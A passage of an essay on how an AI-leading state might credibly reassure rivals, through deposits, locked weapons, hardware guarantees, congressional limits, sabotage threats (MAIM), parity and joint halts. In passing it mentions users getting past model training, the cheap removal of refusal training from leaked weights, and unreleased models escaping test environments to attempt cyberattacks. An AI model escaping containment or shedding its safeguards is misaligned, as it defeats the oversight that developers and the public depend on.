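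The leading state would eventually want its deposit back, but if the return date is fixed in advance, an aggressive state can wait for it and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit that the leading state can keep using. It could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and operate them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the leading state broke its promise. Alternatively, the custodian could hold the deposit until some years after the leading state's AI had reached an agreed level. This would protect the rival only temporarily, but the two sides could use the time to negotiate, or the rival could use it to catch up.

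The deposit also has to be large enough, and economic growth may make today's fortunes look small. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or choosing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A government bent on permanent dominance seems unlikely to give up that goal for the sake of artefacts. Chips are more valuable to such a government, but it may be able to do without some of them once its AI systems have designed the weapons it needs.

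The main weakness is that a state able to overrun a nuclear power could probably also take back its deposit by force. If it has an even chance of succeeding, the deposit has to be worth 200 to deter it as well as a secure deposit of 100 would. If the chance is 90%, the deposit has to be worth 1,000. The custodian could reduce the danger by destroying the deposit as soon as an attack on the rival began, because the leading state would then have to strike the rival and the custodian at once.

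### Active shields

Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, proposed active shields, which are weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. Such a weapon might fire only after its sensors detected aggression by the other side, so its owner could not use it to strike first. Patell and Guest class active shields as a foreclosure guarantee. An imperfect shield would still help, because the rival would have less to fear if the leading state's defences would probably work and a first strike would probably fail.

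Permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are a partial precedent. They restrain individual officers, but the government that installed them can open them whenever it likes. An active shield would have to restrain the government too.

The lock on the leading state's weapons would also have to detect an attack, and each side would have a reason to deceive it. The leading state might fake an attack on itself to release its weapons, and the rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. Negotiations over the design could suffer too, since each side would press for a test that it privately knew how to fool.

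A narrower constraint may be easier to agree on. Designers could program a missile to disable itself when it enters the rival's airspace. The missile would then need to determine only its location, not who started the war. That might be harder to fake, but the missile would be useless for retaliation, so the leading state would need another way to deter an attack.

The main weakness of this approach is that the leading state could still use its other weapons. Active shields would have to make up a large part of its forces, and the rival would have to be confident that the leading state had no unconstrained weapons elsewhere that could do the same job.

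### Automatic degradation

Automatic degradation locks or destroys some of the leading state's own assets if it strikes first. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when sensors detect a first strike. This ties the state's hands without depending on voters, allies or a custodian.

Their closest precedent is a diplomatic agreement, endorsed by the UN Security Council in 2015, that lifted sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. If any party to the agreement reported a serious violation, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The agreement shows that governments can accept a penalty that takes effect by default. But the sanctions depended on strong states acting against a weaker one, whereas here the penalty has to work against the strongest state.

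Designers would have to decide whether anyone could stop the penalty once it had begun. An override would allow people to correct a mistake, but a state with a DSA might find a way to use it to escape the penalty. Without an override, a false alarm could be disastrous. If a penalty of 100 has a 1% chance each year of being triggered by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is about 9.6%, and the expected loss is about 9.6. That is almost as bad for a restrained state as the war it was trying to avoid. The rival might also try to cause a false alarm, since it would gain if the penalty crippled the leading state's forces.

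The leading state could also escape the penalty by building new AI systems or weapons outside the scheme. That would take money and time, and the scheme could perhaps count the attempt itself as a violation, but its sensors would then have to detect secret development as well as open attack.

### Limits on the AI systems themselves

Patell and Guest distinguish two kinds of guarantee about AI systems. The leading state could ensure that its systems lack certain abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons. Or it could allow these abilities but ensure that the systems refuse to use them, even if the government orders it.

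Removing an ability would take deliberate effort, because it might develop naturally as systems became more capable in general. One proposed method is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a mechanism on AI chips that enforces agreed limits on what the systems running on them do. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie consider two uses for such mechanisms. States could use them to keep AI from significantly changing the balance of power among major states. Alternatively, states could let the balance shift but use the mechanisms to ensure that a state's AI development did not threaten others' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The second use is much closer to what a restrained leading state would want, since it could still grow faster than its rival.

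The hardware isn't ready. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that developing it might take several more years, and that could be too long if the DSA is close. Even with the hardware, someone would have to decide which kinds of work threatened a nuclear deterrent, and many of them would look like ordinary science.

Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specs so that AI systems refuse to help destroy another country's sovereignty. Under a weak version, the government could promise to audit any removal of these rules, restrict access to systems without them, and make every change to the specs through a public process. This would only make breaking the rules a little slower and more embarrassing. Under the strong version, a foreclosure guarantee, every American system would reliably refuse to give such help.

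Nobody knows how to build the strong version. Users have often gotten AI systems to do things their developers trained them not to do. A government would find this much easier, because it might get hold of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Patell and Guest cite research showing that anyone with the weights can undo this kind of training cheaply. The rival would therefore need to know that the developers had trained the system properly and that nobody had altered it since.

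### Requiring the consent of Congress

Legal limits on the use of force need no new technology. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it first. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who does so must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. Government lawyers have argued that some operations fall outside these rules. In 2011 they said air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and in 2018 they said strikes in Syria were not war in the constitutional sense.

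Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. A more ambitious law would give Congress a larger say in the decision. Either would make a surprise attack more politically damaging. But the wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill, which never passed, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon, so a law with that wording might not cover it.

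Secret operations are a larger gap. The president normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit that notice to eight senior members of Congress. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires an explanation only "in a timely fashion", and Congress and the executive branch have disagreed about what that means. Patell and Guest propose replacing the phrase with a fixed deadline and informing more committees when a covert action might amount to a use of force.

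These reforms would make a reckless decision less likely, which would help reassure a rival that needs only enough confidence to wait. Their main weakness is that they bind a president much better than they bind the country, because Congress itself might approve of exploiting the advantage, and a later Congress could repeal the reforms.

### What the rival would have to verify

A guarantee reassures the rival only if the rival can check it. For limits on AI systems, the rival would need to confirm that the systems it knows about cannot or will not help to destroy it, and that there are no others. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking much of the computing power in the leading state, to make sure no hidden data centre was large enough to train one. The leading state would have good reason to resist, because inspectors who learned how its best systems worked could help the rival to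 copy them.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect if the leading state gives up enough of its advantage. Suppose there is an even chance that the leading state is aggressive, and it promises to give up 80% of its advantage. If it keeps the promise, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 5, well below what it would lose by going to war. If an aggressive state had a one-in-four chance of secretly keeping or rebuilding everything it promised to give up, the expected loss would rise to 10, the most the rival will accept before it stops waiting. If the leading state gave up only 60%, the expected loss would be 10 even without cheating, so verification would have to be perfect. A leading state that wants to keep inspectors out can therefore partly make up for weaker verification by giving up more.

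Ordinary research is harder to deal with. A system that cannot design weapons might still discover a new material or a better way to make precise machines, and people could turn the discovery into a weapon without the system's help. To prevent this, the leading state would have to keep its AI away from much useful science. That would be a heavy loss for a restrained state, which may have wanted powerful AI for peaceful reasons. It would also undermine the main advantage of a penalty, which is that an honest state never incurs it.

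An AI system that would never help to attack the rival might still help to build a successor that would. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system may help to build a successor only if the successor has the same guarantee, including this rule. The guarantee would then pass from one generation to the next. But if each generation preserves it with 95% probability, there is a 37% chance that it will have failed by the ninth generation and a 40% chance by the tenth. A rival that saw an even chance of aggression, and expected an aggressive state to exploit any failure, would stop waiting at the tenth generation.

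The rule could be dangerous even if it worked. Developers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a guarantee that no one can remove limits that ability. Someone could also use the same technique to make harmful principles permanent. The leading state's own citizens might reasonably want their government to be able to revoke the guarantee, which is what the rival fears.

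### How the United States bound itself after 1945

At least one dominant state in history has accepted limits on its own power. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied what the winners of major wars do with their sudden strength. They can dominate the other states, leave them to their disputes, or try to build an order that the others will accept. To build that order, the winner has to convince the other states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

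Ikenberry calls the third choice strategic restraint, and his fullest example is the United States after the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and a security treaty with Japan. These institutions tied other countries to an order that suited the United States, but they also limited how it could use its power. In his phrase, they "limit the returns to power", much as a constitution prevents the winner of one election from taking everything. The United States tried to keep as much freedom of action as it could, but he argues that it still ended up partly bound.

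He argues that a greater imbalance of power makes such a bargain easier to strike, because the strong state can afford to give up more in the short term and the weak ones are more anxious for protection. He also argues that democracies bind themselves more effectively, because their politics are open to view and foreign governments have ways to make themselves heard. Britain had less success with binding institutions in 1815, when most of the states involved were not democracies.

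Other scholars have doubted that the institutions did much binding. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book as a first step but was sceptical of its central idea of binding institutions. In a later exchange with Nau and Schweller, Jervis argued that institutions can change states' incentives, and that habit may be one way they do so. But he conceded that habit is not a strong force when vital interests are at stake. The interests at stake for a rival facing a DSA would be mostly vital ones.

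The effect of the institutions is also hard to separate from that of the Cold War. The United States needed allies against the Soviet Union, which was reason enough to treat them well. Ikenberry accepts this difficulty and puts more weight on what happened after the Cold War. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* argues that the alliances survived the loss of their common enemy because of their binding character, which many realists had overlooked. Their survival is good evidence that the order did not depend entirely on the Soviet threat, but weaker evidence that the institutions would have stopped the United States from doing something it badly wanted to do.

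Ikenberry's explanation also depends on limits that a DSA might remove. A winner that expects its lead to shrink has reason to accept less now in return for an order that will last. Suppose it could gain 10 a year by dominating for ten years, until the others recovered, or 6 a year from an accepted order for thirty years. Without discounting, domination yields 100 and the order yields 180. With a DSA, it could dominate for all thirty years and gain 300. A DSA lasts indefinitely by definition, so the leading state would have no later weakness to insure against. It might not need other states' willing cooperation either, and the promise of that cooperation was a large part of what made restraint worthwhile.

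The end of the Cold War is a closer parallel to the rival's position. Soviet leaders let Germany reunite and join NATO, although this shifted power against them. Ikenberry attributes their acceptance partly to Western institutions, which made it less likely that the West would take advantage of Soviet weakness. If he is right, a great power let the balance shift against it without a fight partly because it judged a stronger opponent to be sufficiently bound. But the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons and could have done the West enormous damage if that judgment had proved wrong.

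The restraints inside a democracy are more likely to survive a decisive strategic advantage, because they do not depend on the strength of other countries. Courts, elections and a free press could still hold back a government that no foreign power could threaten. But they would have to work quickly, and against a government that might need far fewer soldiers and officials to carry out its orders. They also protect citizens much better than they protect foreigners, who cannot vote.

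## The case for sabotage threats, parity or a joint halt in place of trust

The approaches discussed so far require the rival to depend on the leading state's good intentions or on something that binds that state. Patell and Guest present restraint as only one option to weigh against other ways of preventing war, and several writers on AI think no government should have to rely on another's restraint. They want to prevent any state from gaining a DSA. Some would threaten to sabotage the AI projects of a state that might gain one, some would keep the strongest powers level with each other, and some want all of those powers to stop before they build the most dangerous systems.

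### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper on how great powers would respond to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. They predicted that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance, using cyberattacks or even physical strikes on data centres. Because every power would know this, they argued, none would openly bid for dominance. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

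MAIM is only loosely parallel to nuclear deterrence, which rests on the threat to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the saboteur doesn't have to admit responsibility. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start a project, whoever the saboteur is.

They see little use in assurances. "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them," they write, and they doubt that an American promise to use ASI only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. They think the most likely route to dominance is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and a small lead quickly becomes a huge one. They want states to tie their threats to that activity, start with mild sabotage, escalate only if it fails, and keep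 talking about where the limits lie. They also argue that sabotage is feasible now, because frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A rival that loses little by using sabotage will act at a lower chance of aggression. In the running example, a rival whose only option is war attacks if it thinks the chance of aggression is above 20%. If it can use sabotage to prevent the decisive strategic advantage while losing only 1, it will act on any chance above 2%. The threshold also depends on how likely sabotage is to work and how likely it is to start a war.

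| Rival's option | Expected cost to the rival | Chance of stopping the DSA | Rival acts if the chance of aggression is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| Sabotage | 1 | 100% | 2% |
| Sabotage with a 30% risk of war | 1 + 3 = 4 | 100% | 8% |
| Sabotage of a well-protected project | 1 | 10% | 20% |

The policy therefore requires more trust from the rival, at least if the leading state wants its projects left alone, even though supporters offer it as a substitute for trust. It may still be worthwhile, since a few wrecked data centres are much better than a war.

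### Does the threat deter the race or invite early attacks?

The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, objected that a state that halts its own AI programme loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well risk sabotage. Suppose an aggressive state loses 1 each time sabotage works and gains 100 each time sabotage fails. It will keep trying even if sabotage works 98 times in 100, because it loses only 98 in those attempts and gains 200 in the other two. The threat of a heavier attack would deter it better, but such an attack would also be more likely to start a war.

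Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats aimed at intelligence recursion would push the state towards less risky methods, and protecting its projects would use up money it could have spent on research. If it protected them anyway, refused inspections and ignored milder attacks, other states would have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions.

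How much a leading state will sacrifice to protect its AI against sabotage can help reveal whether it is aggressive. Suppose that the peaceful uses of powerful AI are worth 15 to either type of state, and that an aggressive one would gain another 100 from exploitation. If protection means giving up 10, both types will accept that and the rival learns nothing. If it means giving up 50, only the aggressive type will. An aggressive state's willingness to sacrifice more makes large sacrifices useless as proof of restraint, but here it helps the rival recognise a threat. In practice the evidence would be less clear, because a restrained state also has to guard its AI against thieves and terrorists.

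In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A government could also make the opposite mistake if it saw a country stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concluded that the country was close to superintelligence.

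False alarms do more harm when the threshold for attacking is low. Suppose 2% of large AI projects would end in exploitation, and some warning sign appears in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. A project that shows the sign then has about a 16% chance of being dangerous. A rival that could respond only with war would wait, but one that could sabotage the project with little effort or risk would attack, and roughly five in six of its attacks would hit harmless projects. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks first because it expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to success.

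Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened rival might turn to sabotage even without a doctrine for it. But some policies that go with MAIM make sabotage easier and lower c. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, where destroying them would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity.

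The argument for sabotage threats is that a well-protected project could be worse than a vulnerable one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. In the last row of the table, for example, a rival that puts the chance of aggression at 30% gains only 0.5 on balance from sabotage that works one time in ten, but gains 5 by going to war. A rival that can see that its means of sabotage will soon stop working also has a reason to use them now.

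Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, nonetheless recommend greater resilience to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American progress. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as the 1990 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to give priority to weapons that could survive an attack, so that neither would gain by striking first. But unlike a surviving missile, which lets its owner retaliate, an AI project that survives an attack may go on to produce a DSA. Protecting the leading state's data centres would therefore do little to reassure a rival unless the rival's own nuclear forces were also secure. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, so his alternative to threats of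 preventive war relies partly on the assurance that Hendrycks and Khoja distrust.

### Why a threat also needs a promise

Thomas Schelling thought that deterrence needed assurances as well as threats. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, summarises Schelling's conditions. The opponent has to understand the threat, believe it, and stand to lose something it values. It also has to believe that it won't be punished if it complies.

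If the rival loses little by sabotaging, its threat to sabotage is easier to believe, but its promise to leave a harmless project alone is harder to believe. The two countries' companies compete, so slowing down even a harmless project might be worth 2 to the rival. If the rival loses 1 by sabotaging, it gains by attacking whatever the leading state does, and the leading state gets nothing for complying. If it loses 3, it will leave alone a project it is sure is harmless, but will still attack one that it thinks has more than a 2% chance of ending in exploitation. (At 2%, the rival gains 1 in expected safety and 2 from slowing a competitor, which equals its loss.) The bargain is therefore more credible if sabotage has some negative consequence for the rival. The leading state could create one by threatening to retaliate for unprovoked sabotage. This threat is easier to make believable than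 the leading state's own promise of restraint, because the leading state is the stronger side and will remain so.

Lonergan doubts that a state could deter others from developing ASI even if they believed its assurances. Nobody can describe such a system precisely or identify the point at which it becomes dangerous, and if governments expect an enormous advantage from it, no available punishment may be enough to deter them. She expects states to have more success deterring particular uses of military AI. She notes that autonomous weapons could weaken reassurance, because an opponent might doubt that anyone could call them off in time. Still, she thinks threats to energy supplies, data centres and access to chips might influence a state's calculations.

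Schelling also distinguished threats from warnings, as the newsletter essay *Coercive Cooperation* explains. A threat commits a state to a punishment it might later prefer not to carry out, while a warning only tells the opponent what the state will do in its own interest. Sabotage under MAIM is closer to a warning, which makes it credible, because a state that feared for its survival would want to stop the project anyway. But the state cannot easily promise to hold back, since it will want to sabotage the project until it believes the project is safe.

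The leading state therefore still has to convince its rival about what is happening in certain data centres this year. This is easier in one respect, because the rival doesn't need to know what some future government will want. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the stronger forms of MAIM include verification, and they hope only to delay ASI for some years while states arrange something more stable. Delaney goes further and thinks stability depends crucially on verification, because without it each side would feel pressure to break out first.

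### Keeping the great powers level

Delaney also describes a future in which the United States and China develop AI slowly and safely together, each able to sabotage the other if it tries to pull ahead. He presents this as the policy conclusion of the argument for MAIM, not as his own settled view. In his account, reaching ASI first does not by itself give a state control over the others. Control depends on the gap in capabilities, so a China that always stayed nearly as good as the United States would probably keep its independence. If the gap stayed that small, neither state would reach the last stage of Patell and Guest's game, in which it can exploit a DSA.

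How close the two sides have to stay depends on how fast AI advances. If AI capability doubles every year, a country two months behind has 89% of the leader's capability. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same country has 25%. Critics of MAIM point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion, in which AI improves AI, could make that gap insurmountable. Parity is therefore much easier to keep if both sides also slow down.

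Someone would have to maintain parity. Delaney notes that China has less computing power, so it might fall behind even if it had the same models. The leading state would then have to slow down or help its rival catch up, and its own citizens might ask why they should pay to strengthen an adversary. Some parity might arise without an agreement, because the rival can steal the leader's research. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that this creates a dilemma for an American ASI project. If spies can get at its research, China can keep pace, but if they cannot, China has more reason to attack. A government that stopped all leaks might therefore remove something that had reassured its rival.

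Parity also leaves two states with very powerful weapons, and each may fear that the other will strike first. *Coercive Cooperation* proposes that both states use AI to build defences, and that each have a way to verify that the other's weapons are suitable only for defence. The essay illustrates the choice with these payoffs.

| | Other side builds defences | Other side seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
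| Build defences | 95 | −100 |
| Seek dominance | 100 | Uncertain, perhaps 100 or −100 |

The essay argues that informed states would choose mutual defence if they had confidence in each other. But on these figures, a state that was sure of the other's good faith would still gain 5 by seeking dominance, so verification has to remove the incentive to cheat. If being caught in time leads to an open contest worth 0 on average, a chance of detection above 5% is enough to make cheating worth less than mutual defence. The essay concedes that its figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". For a government that valued victory at 190, the chance of detection would have to be above 50%.

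A larger problem is that the defences do not exist yet. The essay predicts that advanced AI will make it possible to design and build them on a huge scale, so at least one state must have that AI before the defences are ready. If the leading state gets the AI first, its rival has to trust that state during the same period when Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on sabotage.

### Stopping together

Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build ASI, and they argue that doing so is in each state's own interest. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that if both assumptions hold, a race defeats its own purpose.

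A state that races gives its rivals a reason to attack. Rivals that did not understand what ASI meant would have no such reason, but they would not be racing either, so the state would not need to hurry. The project would need too much energy, equipment and staff to keep secret. Rivals might also hold off if they expected to win, but this would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Even without a war, ASI would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, and its developers would then find it hardest to control. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier.

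Racing can still make sense for a government that expects others to race anyway. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of any ASI it builds. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally disastrous, so it builds. A treaty would change the decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%.

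They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to halt if the other halts and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would race whatever the other did. These are their illustrative payoffs for one state:

| | Other side halts | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(Their published table gives these values only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Read in the usual order, it would make halting the better choice in every case.)

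On these figures, a state should halt if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will halt too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. They do not expect states to bind themselves with penalties, because no realistic penalty could outweigh a threat to survival. Verification does not change the payoffs, but it exposes a state that cheats, which then faces a race instead of winning alone.

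The payoff of 0 for a state that halts alone seems too high, since Katzke and Futerman themselves count being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If the payoff is −50, as in the running example, each side needs to be about 86% confident that the other has halted. If a race between them is so dangerous that its outcome is worth −40, the required confidence falls to about 56%. In a RAND model of the race to human-level AI, the choice to accelerate also depends on how the perceived benefits of being first compare with the perceived risks.

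The payoffs also leave out any desire for dominance. An aggressive state might value racing alone at 100 instead of 2, and would then race even if it knew that the other side had stopped. It might still hold back for fear of its own technology. If losing control of ASI meant a loss of 50, it would prefer a reliable halt once it put the chance of losing control above 60%. A halt has this advantage over promises of restraint because an uncontrollable system would threaten an aggressive government as much as a peaceful one, but the advantage disappears if the aggressive government trusts its engineers to keep control.

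Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The figures above support this for governments that mainly want to be safe or that think ASI is very hard to control, but not for a government that wants to dominate and believes it can.

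### Getting a rival to agree, and checking that it has stopped

A freeze that preserves the current ranking might suit the leading state better than its rival. Goldstein and Salib (2026) take up this problem in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI. Several unreleased models had recently broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a "pacing" deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

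If throttling means holding back China's AI industry, Schelling's condition applies to this threat as well. Suppose China would lose 8 units from throttling and 5 from signing the deal. Signing leaves China 3 units better off if it prevents the throttling. But if China sees more than a three-in-eight chance that the United States will throttle it anyway, it does better to refuse. China could reasonably suspect this, since the United States has commercial and military reasons to hold it back whatever it signs. Carrying out the threat would also widen the American lead, giving China more reason to fear a DSA.

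Both sides would then need assurance against secret work. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to help an attacker. Katzke and Futerman think ASI is a favourable case, because a project would need huge, visible data centres and no country's economy would yet depend on ASI. They admit that verification would be harder if developers could train ASI across many small sites or with far less computing power. It could also be harder because most frontier AI companies, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, plan to automate AI research. The permitted commercial work and the forbidden project might then use the same chips in the same building.

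How long a secret project takes matters as much as how visible it is. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leading state is aggressive and will cheat, and that the rival has a 50% chance of discovering a secret project in any three months. If the project takes a year, a cheating state has a 1-in-16 chance of finishing it undetected, so the overall risk that the rival faces a finished secret project is about 1.9%. If the project takes three months, that risk is 15%. A rival that can respond only with war would tolerate either risk, but one that could sabotage the project with little harm to itself would tolerate only the 1.9% risk. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections recursion takes months to years to produce ASI. David Abecassis, one of their critics, argues that it could take days to weeks, in which case a halt would have to begin well before recursion did.

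Discovering a secret project helps the rival only if the rival can then act against it. Katzke and Futerman expect the fear of war to deter most cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary states would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could also stop anyone who broke it. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the rival has to keep its means of sabotage throughout the halt, and the leading state has to trust the rival not to use them while the leading state complies.

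## Are assurances from stronger states believed?

Even a joint halt depends on promises, which scholars of coercion call assurances. The stronger the state giving an assurance, the more its rival needs it to be true. Researchers have begun to test whether rivals would believe such assurances, which is partly an empirical question.

### Power and a record of restraint

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) starts from the poor record of American threats. An earlier review of 15 prominent American attempts at coercion found no complete successes, and more failures than partial successes. Cebul and his co-authors think coercion often fails for lack of the assurance that, as Schelling argued, has to accompany a threat. Power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so, since a state that would probably win a war can come back with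 another demand.

In March 2018 they tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. Two details varied at random: whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or pressed Vietnam for more.

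Respondents then used five-point scales to rate how likely China was to challenge American forces in the region if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave way.

| Version of the story | Change in belief in China's assurance | Change in belief in China's threat |
|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | −0.18 | +0.40 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | +0.34 | No detectable change |

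Superiority made China's assurance less credible, but a record of restraint more than offset this effect. The record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Cebul and colleagues found no evidence that the benefit of a good record depended on whether China was strong or weak.

The effects are small, however. Suppose the five answers are evenly spaced between no chance and certainty, which is only a rough way to read them. Respondents who heard that China had pressed Vietnam for more then saw about a 57% chance that China would challenge American forces even after getting the islands. Among those who heard that it had kept its word, the figure was just under 49%. The rival in the running example strikes if it sees more than a 20% chance of exploitation, so it would strike in both cases. (Harassing another country's forces is much less drastic than exploitation, so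 the same people would probably have given exploitation a lower chance.)

Superiority also made respondents less willing to resist, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. A leading state may not get the same effect. Its power would make its threat to punish an attack more believable, but it would also make waiting look worse to the rival, which is tempted to attack because it fears what will happen if it waits.

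A good record can help because it suggests that a state's aims are limited and gives the state a reputation to lose. Cebul and colleagues point to Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria in 1866 and later built a network of treaties to reassure Germany's neighbours. They credit him with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for decades. His successors undid much of his work, which is an example of the type-shift problem.

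Muammar Gaddafi believed assurances from the United States, a much stronger state, that it would not try to overthrow him. He had sought them repeatedly, and he received them before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme. In 2011, less than a decade later, the United States joined a military intervention against his government. Cebul and his co-authors say that this arguably broke the assurances.

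They also accept that a reputation can solve a commitment problem only if the state values that reputation more than what it would gain by breaking its word.

### What a broken promise costs

In the story about Vietnam, the version of China with a bad record had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken agreement. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the two by keeping the behaviour the same and varying whether it broke a commitment. In May 2024 he gave 1,515 American adults a story in which either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace.

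Learning of the broken commitment lowered belief in China's future promises by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and belief in Japan's by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. On Takei's yes-or-no measure, the share of people who thought they were likely to believe future promises fell by 18 percentage points for China and 5 for Japan, and the 5-point fall could have been due to chance.

Takei expected this difference, because people tend to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and a friend's on its circumstances. The difference gives reason to doubt that reputation will restrain a leading state. Such a state most wants to keep the goodwill of its allies, and if allies react as Takei's respondents did to Japan, they will forgive it fairly easily for breaking a promise to a common rival.

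The results were also weaker on other measures. Takei asked whether respondents supported the change of policy, would work with the country's government, and trusted its government and citizens. Three of the eight comparisons showed a significant penalty, and none showed that the penalty was larger for China than for Japan. People who no longer believed a country's promises were still willing to cooperate with it on shared concerns.

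Takei leaves open whether reputation costs make a promise more credible. They can do so only if the rival notices them and thinks they are large enough to matter. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* offers some evidence that rivals would notice. In its survey experiment, 1,404 Americans correctly perceived that a foreign leader who backed down from a threat would face a penalty at home. They thought the penalty would be about as large for a dictator as for a democratic leader. If the same is true of promises, voters' power to punish their leader gives a democracy little extra credibility abroad.

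### Senders expect too much

A rival may not take a costly signal as the sender meant it. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this in three controlled experiments on threats. Senders who were randomly assigned a high level of resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, the receivers did not give way as the senders expected.

His later experiments on the four kinds of cost supported the theory more, since large costs of every kind made a threat more credible. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully. Together they suggest that receivers respond to some costly signals, but that a sender would be unwise to rely on this.

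People may believe conciliatory signals less readily than threats. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment with a representative sample of Americans, respondents saw the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the removal of even a large part of it as conciliatory. If officials think the same way, one hostile move by a leading state could undo the trust it had gained from many friendly ones.

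Governments may have noticed that purely wasteful gestures persuade few people. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk-cost signals in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. States therefore seem rarely to send the signal that theorists have studied most closely, even when they want to look tough.

### A power shift in the laboratory

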